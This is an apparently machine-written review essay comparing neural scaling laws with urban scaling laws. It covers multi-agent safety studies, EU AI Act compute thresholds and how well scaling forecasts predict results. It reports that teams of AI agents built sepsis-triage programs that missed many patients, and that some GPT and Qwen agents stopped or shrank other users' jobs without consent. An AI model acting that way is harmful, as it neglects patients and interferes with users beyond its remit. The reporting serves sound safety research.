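As long as the distribution stays the same, the method overstates risk more often than it understates it. It also overstates the risk from ordinary users if the test queries were written to extract dangerous information. But attackers deliberately look for whatever the tests missed, so forecasts of misuse are more likely to be too low. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from live traffic, which would catch gradual changes in what users ask but not an attack that nobody has tried yet.

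### Nine agents instead of one

Suppose an agent working alone notices a safety problem half the time. If nine agents checked independently, at least one would notice it 99.8% of the time. This calculation assumes that agents in a team behave as they would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with five of Anthropic's Claude models and found that teams usually did worse than a single agent.

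In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. In the other programming task, they built a news recommender that had to attract many views while avoiding misinformation, although most of the popular articles were misinformation.

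Each model worked either alone or as a team of one project manager and eight programmers. The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the second.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (the most capable) | 59 | 3 |
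| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. The most capable model had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other, so a developer can't use the model's capability or the gap on a different task to predict how a team will behave.

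Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The programmers mostly kept to their own parts, and nobody took responsibility for the whole, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

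Controlling for the behaviours doesn't prove they caused the gap, because whatever led an agent to test the program may also have made it more cautious in other ways. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis scores back to the level of a single agent, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the recommender. Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. On a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals, an AI judge rated teams of Opus 4.1 agents less ethical than a single agent, and appointing an independent ethics lead removed the gap.

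These gaps are probably larger than those on ordinary work, because Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks on which an earlier study had already found a gap, and they deliberately set conflicting goals.

### One agent for each user

The agents in that study worked towards shared goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents, each serving one user and sharing a limited resource, with a single agent, the coordinator, that served everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5, when the separate agents could message each other.

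| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI use | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes merged in time, as a share of the best plan | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

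In a fourth setting, where agents arranged shared meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

Most of these results measure how well a group gets things done, not safety. But nine of the 25 meal and trip scenarios involved a safety need, such as eating early because of medication, and the coordinator did better on those too. Some agents also harmed other users directly. With the shared budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so about 0.6 times and Opus 5 never did.

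Unlike Srinivasan and colleagues, Paliskara and colleagues varied team size. In the budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. For GPT-5.6-sol, the average rose only from 3.3 to 4. An urban researcher would call this strongly sublinear. But the large and small teams faced different scenarios, so the figures don't give a usable exponent.

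The comparison changes the information each agent has as well as the number of agents, because the coordinator sees every request and a separate agent at first sees only one. But missing information can't explain the whole gap. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a clinic patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

The remedies depended on the setting. Adding a leader who ranked jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but not teams of 16. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's results. For meals and trips, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. With the block, 73% of the runs that Opus 5 had previously failed succeeded, but 46% succeeded when repeated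 without it, so the block accounts for about 27 percentage points.

Assuming that a group of agents is as safe as its members is more likely to understate risk than to overstate it. The size of the error depends on how the agents are organised as well as how many there are, much as contacts between residents matter in Bettencourt's theory of cities.

### Why regulators count compute

The EU's AI Act uses a model's training compute to decide whether its developer (the "provider") has extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count that compute. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.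 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Commission uses compute mostly for practical reasons. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. Providers also know it early, because they have to reserve the computers before a large training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, even if training isn't finished and nobody can test the model yet.

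The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as an initial filter, because some models trained with a lot of it may be harmless and some trained with little may be dangerous.

A lower threshold, 10^23 operations, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The draft figure was 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its example models, which academics and nonprofits had trained for research, were unrepresentative. The choice of which models to include therefore raised the threshold tenfold, just as the choice of which towns to include changed the exponents in France.

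### What moves a model across the line

The guidelines treat a large pretraining run and everything the same provider later builds on it as one model. Further training can therefore push a model over the compute threshold after its release. Providers must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including any data they discard. They needn't count the compute used to generate public synthetic data or to run safety tests or failed experiments.

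A model's status can depend on these rules. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its provider trains it on 12 trillion tokens, 1.5 trillion of which are synthetic. The provider produced the synthetic tokens by generating 15 trillion with a model of the same size and discarding nine tenths of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter.

| What the provider counts | Operations | Above the line? |
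|---|---|---|
| Training only | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Training and the synthetic text it kept | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Training and all the synthetic text, as the guidelines require | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same model, if all the synthetic text is public | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |

The model is identical in every row. Even a real 42% increase in compute would make little difference to what a model can do. With an exponent of about −0.15, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, it would lower the reducible loss by only 5%. The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by 30%, which is about two months of growth if training compute rises fourfold a year. Errors like these matter for a model's legal status but hardly affect its risk.

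Other choices can change the count much more. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count. A small model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations might learn from one trained with 10^26, so the count would leave out 50 times as much compute as it includes. By contrast, the guidelines' simple formula can overstate the compute for mixture-of-experts models, because it is meant for dense models and multiplies total parameters by tokens. If a model had ten times as many total parameters as active ones, the formula would overstate its compute tenfold.

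A company that modifies another company's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will stay below this threshold. On a literal reading, three companies could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, without any of them becoming a provider. Compute is a particularly poor measure of risk here, because removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests can take very little training.

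### A fixed line and improving recipes

The threshold becomes less accurate as training recipes improve. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency improves 2.83-fold a year. At that rate, capabilities that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the threshold. If the aim is to catch models above a fixed level of danger, the threshold will miss more of them as efficiency improves.

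The Act, however, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission says this isn't a fixed level. By that definition, the threshold increasingly overstates risk, because it also covers models well behind the leading ones. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Raising it would exempt more models that are behind the leaders, but it would also miss more small, efficient ones.

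The Act provides ways to correct both errors. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the count implies, using evidence such as benchmark forecasts from scaling analyses, so the choice of curve or of the smaller models used to fit it could affect a legal decision. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But providers have an incentive to contest false alarms, while a dangerous model below the threshold gets extra scrutiny only if someone notices it, so the errors that remain are more likely to understate risk.

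A model's training compute is also the same whether a customer runs one copy or a team of nine, so the threshold can't reflect the differences Srinivasan and colleagues found between single agents and teams.

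## Are neural scaling laws on firmer ground than urban ones?

Marquis and Barthelemy make one exception to their criticism of cross-sectional exponents, which they say have a clear meaning when large systems are scaled-up versions of small ones and history matters little. Their example is Kleiber's law, the 3/4-power rule for animals' metabolic rates. Under this rule, an animal 10,000 times heavier than another needs only 1,000 times as much energy. A mouse doesn't grow into an elephant, but both supply their cells through branching airways and blood vessels with a similar geometry, and the exponent describes how that geometry works at different sizes. They argue that cities don't meet the condition because geography, technology and institutions make each one develop differently.

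Marquis and Barthelemy don't discuss neural networks, so applying their condition to AI is an inference.

### Models built to be alike

Scaling ladders meet the condition fairly well. Developers normally train each model in a ladder from scratch, so a model with 7 billion parameters has no history as a smaller model. Developers also need a comparison across sizes, because they are planning a new, larger model rather than growing an existing one.

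Researchers have to work to keep small and large models similar, because copying every setting from a small model to a large one can make the two less alike. Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its code, data and mistakes, sets the size and training of its Delphi models by rule. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, includes a correction for the amount of text in the learning-rate rule, which halves the rate when there is ten times as much text.

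Training text needs similar care. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder of models from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, built to guide a model with 23 billion active parameters. If the final run used a source of text four times, a small run with a tenth as much training would use only 40% of that source, without repeating any of it. A small collection of excellent text would therefore look more useful in the small run than it would be in the final one. Beam's developers cut down the sources for the small runs so that every run made about the same number of passes through each.

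Comparisons of models from different developers don't meet the condition, and neither does the trend in time horizons, because the larger or later models also differ in data and training recipes. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge sets a narrower limit, writing that clear scaling laws exist only for how loss on a fixed kind of text depends on the number of parameters and the amount of that text.

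### Forecasts made in advance

In 2023 OpenAI reported that, shortly after GPT-4's training began, it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so outsiders couldn't repeat the fit.

Recent forecasts are easier to check. Marin fitted a law to Delphi runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations, then registered a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. That run took 10^23 operations, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. The error is small even compared with the expected improvement, at about 1% of it, since by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that much extra compute would lower the loss from about 2.46 to 2.01.

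*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a similar success outside language. Its models learn from records of particle collisions, and the five large ones began training only after the law was complete. *ArchSpace* (2026) also froze its fitted laws before training at larger budgets. Its predictions were off by 0.32% on average and never by more than 0.5%.

| Models | Distance beyond the fit | Error in the loss |
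|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | At least 10,000 times the compute | Small, but no figure published |
| Largest Delphi model (2026) | 333 times the compute | Within 0.2% |
| Particle-physics models (2026) | Up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| Small language models, some with repeated text (2026) | 2 to 20 times the parameters | Typically about 8% |

The last row comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), which fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict existing runs with up to 600 million parameters. Some of those runs made 64 passes over their training text. The paper says the law transfers cleanly, but that seems generous, because 333 times the compute lowers the loss by only 18% in the Delphi example, and an 8% error is nearly half of that reduction.

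Even with a good ladder, the forecast depends on how the curve is fitted. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on the seven largest Delphi runs. Marin's forecasts missed the loss by 0.018 on average, while a standard Chinchilla-type fit to the smaller runs missed by 0.149. At the scale of the largest run, an error of 0.149 is equivalent to misjudging the compute by more than a factor of ten. The comparison also suggests that the 0.2% result was better than Marin's average, since 0.018 is 0.6% to 0.9% of a loss between 2 and 3.

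Test scores are harder to forecast than losses. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that predictions of how often a model solves problems were reliable only if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

Urban researchers have no comparable record. They could fit a law to small cities and use it to predict wages in large ones, but those wages are already known.

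### Where 7/6 and 5/6 come from

The two fields are closer when it comes to explaining their exponents. *Mathematical models to explain the origin of urban scaling laws* (Ribeiro and Rybski, 2021) gives a shortened version of Bettencourt's 2013 derivation.

It starts with a resident who moves around a city and can interact with anyone close enough to the route. The resident covers a strip of land that has the same area in every city. In a city with N people and land area A, the number of people in that strip is proportional to N/A. If each meeting produces the same output on average, total output is

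Y ∝ N × N/A = N²/A

Crossing the city costs each resident an amount proportional to its width, √A, so total travel costs are proportional to N × √A. Bettencourt assumes that output keeps pace with these costs. Setting N²/A proportional to N × √A gives

A ∝ N^(2/3)

Larger cities are therefore denser, and the typical distance between neighbours, √(A/N), shrinks as N^(−1/6). If each resident needs a stretch of road, pipe or cable proportional to that distance, the total area of the network is

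A_n ∝ N × N^(−1/6) = N^(5/6)

This is the exponent for infrastructure. People meet on the network and not in the empty land around it, so A_n replaces A in the formula for output:

Y ∝ N²/N^(5/6) = N^(7/6)

In the shortened version, travel costs grow as N^(4/3), faster than the output that is supposed to cover them. Bettencourt's full model calculates these costs on the network, where they grow as N^(7/6), the same rate as output.

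Since output is proportional to N²/A_n, the exponents for output and infrastructure should add up to 2, whatever their separate values. The measured American exponents, 1.126 for output and 0.849 for roads, add up to 1.975, with an uncertainty of about 0.044 if their errors are independent. The sum agrees with the theory, even though 1.126 alone is slightly too low. These data support the link between output and the network better than they support the assumptions that fix the network's exponent at 5/6.

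The theory would be in doubt if the exponents for functional cities had a sum clearly different from 2 in several countries. It also implies that residents have about 12% more contacts each time a city's population doubles, which researchers could check with phone records. It gives every kind of social output the same exponent, although the 2007 estimates ran from 1.12 for American wages to 1.34 for private research employment. In a rival model by Yang and colleagues, which Ribeiro and Rybski also describe, exponents can differ because activities that need more collaborators scale more steeply.

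Other models in the review start from quite different premises, such as an attraction between people that weakens with distance, and some lead to the same results. A match with the measured exponents therefore can't show which mechanism produces them. Bettencourt also published the value of 7/6 six years after the measurements, so it wasn't an advance prediction.

### Rival explanations of the neural exponents

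Neural exponents also have competing explanations. In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), Millidge argues that scaling laws come mainly from the data, though he calls himself "pretty uncertain". His argument starts from the patterns in natural text and images. A few patterns account for most of the variation in a dataset, and the shares of the rest shrink as a power law.

Millidge suggests that networks learn the strongest patterns fastest. Lavie and colleagues show why this happens in linear regression, where patterns with more variance are easier to learn. If a model ten times larger learns ten times as many patterns, the unlearned remainder falls as a power law, by the same sum as in the quantization model. But in Millidge's account the network learns all the patterns in parallel at different speeds, so they don't have to appear suddenly.

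Researchers can test the data-based account by training one architecture on datasets whose patterns weaken at different rates. If the exponent stayed the same, the account would be wrong, at least in its strong form. Millidge's version is harder to refute because he says architecture also affects scaling. He says mixture-of-experts models scale better than ordinary ones and older LSTM networks scale worse. In a follow-up, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), he writes that power-law structure is common in natural datasets. That might explain why so many kinds of model have scaling laws, but it doesn't predict a particular exponent.

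Liu and Gore cite another data-based theory, which uses the statistics of language to derive an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for the amount of text. This range agrees with the early part of training, but the two fits to the Chinchilla runs gave higher exponents of 0.28 and 0.37.

Liu and Gore's own proposal, as described earlier, is that general features of current models fix the exponents. For a model with width m and l layers, trained on D tokens, their formula is

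reducible loss = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_l/l

They trace the term for text to how slowly a model sharpens its probabilities once they are concentrated on a few tokens. The width term arises because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The depth term arises because many layers make similar corrections, and their errors average out.

A model of width m and depth l has about 12 × m² × l parameters. For a given parameter count N, the loss is lowest when m/l equals c_m/(2 × c_l). Width and depth then each grow as N^(1/3), so their combined contribution to the loss falls as N^(−1/3). When compute C is split optimally between parameters and tokens, both grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Halving it would take 64 times the compute whether the model learns from novels or computer code, because data and architecture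 would change only the prefactors, and through them the best number of tokens per parameter.

The evidence is strongest for training time. When Liu and Gore let the exponent vary in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence for width and depth is weaker, since they estimated three constants from six models. In most of their main fits, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the prefactors. A good fit then shows that the predicted exponents are possible, but other exponents might also fit.

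The proposal would be wrong if changing the text or architecture altered the exponent in large, well-tuned models. Liu and Gore expect looped models, which send text through the same layers several times, to have the usual exponents. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a suitable experiment, with separate ladders for ordinary and looped models over a similar range of compute. However, it estimates the irreducible loss from the ordinary ladder and uses that value for the others, so an error in that estimate could create or hide a difference between the exponents.

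Existing measurements already seem to conflict with the proposal. Gundlach and colleagues measured compute exponents of −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs, both far from −0.167. Liu and Gore could reply that these models were tiny and that their formula applies only to large, well-trained ones. They also suggest that data-based theories might describe early training and their own theory later training. This is plausible, but they would need to say in advance where the early stage ends. Otherwise they could assign any exponent that contradicts their theory to that stage, much as defenders of urban scaling can attribute contrary results to the choice of city boundary.

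### Recipes that fail on the way up

A ladder predicts a large run only if the recipe still works at that size. The Marin team documented a failure at 32 billion parameters, using a scaled-up version of a recipe that had trained an 8-billion-parameter model without trouble. Training went roughly as expected for about 70,000 steps, though with more sudden spikes in the loss. By 80,000 steps, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the team could no longer control the spikes.

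Neither limiting the size of the parameter updates nor switching to another optimiser solved the problem. The team finally added a normalisation step to the attention layers and continued from the same parameters. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the model returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens. Near the end of training, the team also replaced some of the mathematics data, which contained test questions, and changed how it shuffled the text.

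The finished model had spent 42% of its training under the old architecture, so, like a city, it had its own history. More small runs might not have revealed the problem. An earlier trial at 70 billion parameters had also been stable without the extra normalization, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows how uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast less certain the further it extends beyond the small runs. The paper also notes that a change in the data or the optimisation can change the curve itself. The usual statistical error bars don't cover this, because they assume that the same curve continues.

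A ladder can also lead researchers to the wrong recipe even when training goes smoothly. Lourie and colleagues compared Transformers with normalization layers before each main operation (pre-norm) and after it (post-norm). Pre-norm was better at the sizes they tested, from 4 million to 134 million parameters. The fitted laws implied that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if the two shared one.

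It seems more natural to assume that both designs have the same irreducible loss, since they learn from the same text, but results from the small models can't confirm this. Laws fitted to separate samples of 128 runs agreed well near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm partly because it was easier to tune, which the scaling law doesn't measure.

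### Missing failures and missing data

The recent forecasts above missed the loss by less than 1%, except those for models trained on repeated text. Either scaling laws work very well under a fixed recipe, or developers publish mainly their successes. Suppose forecast errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%. About 38% of forecasts would land within 1%, and if developers published only those, the method would look much more accurate than it was.

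Nobody seems to have counted the unpublished failures, so the size of this bias is unknown. The indirect evidence is mixed. Lourie and colleagues write that scaling laws have yet to let researchers experiment cheaply, as was promised, and they cite the survey by Li and colleagues as finding many published laws hard to reproduce. But they blame much of the trouble at small sizes on poor tuning, which developers can fix.

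Registering a forecast before the run makes a failure harder to hide. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a second forecast from the Marin team, a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The model's actual loss was lower. As a test of the scaling law, a loss below the forecast is as much an error as one above it, but developers may be less inclined to investigate it because the model turned out better than expected.

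Outsiders also lack the data to check most large models. Some companies explain part of their method, as Microsoft AI (2026) does in describing the scaling-focused framework behind a model with a trillion total parameters. But Marin points out that the developers of Qwen and Gemma release their models' parameters without the details of their pretraining data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these developers used the same recipe for their large models as for their small ones. The largest run in Marin's open forecasts used 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

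Urban researchers can check each other's work more easily because they share data. Three teams could argue about American carbon dioxide emissions because they all had the same emissions map, and Cottineau and colleagues could redraw French cities 4,914 times because the census figures were available. AI companies can run far better experiments than any urban researcher, but for the largest models they are usually the only ones who can examine the results.
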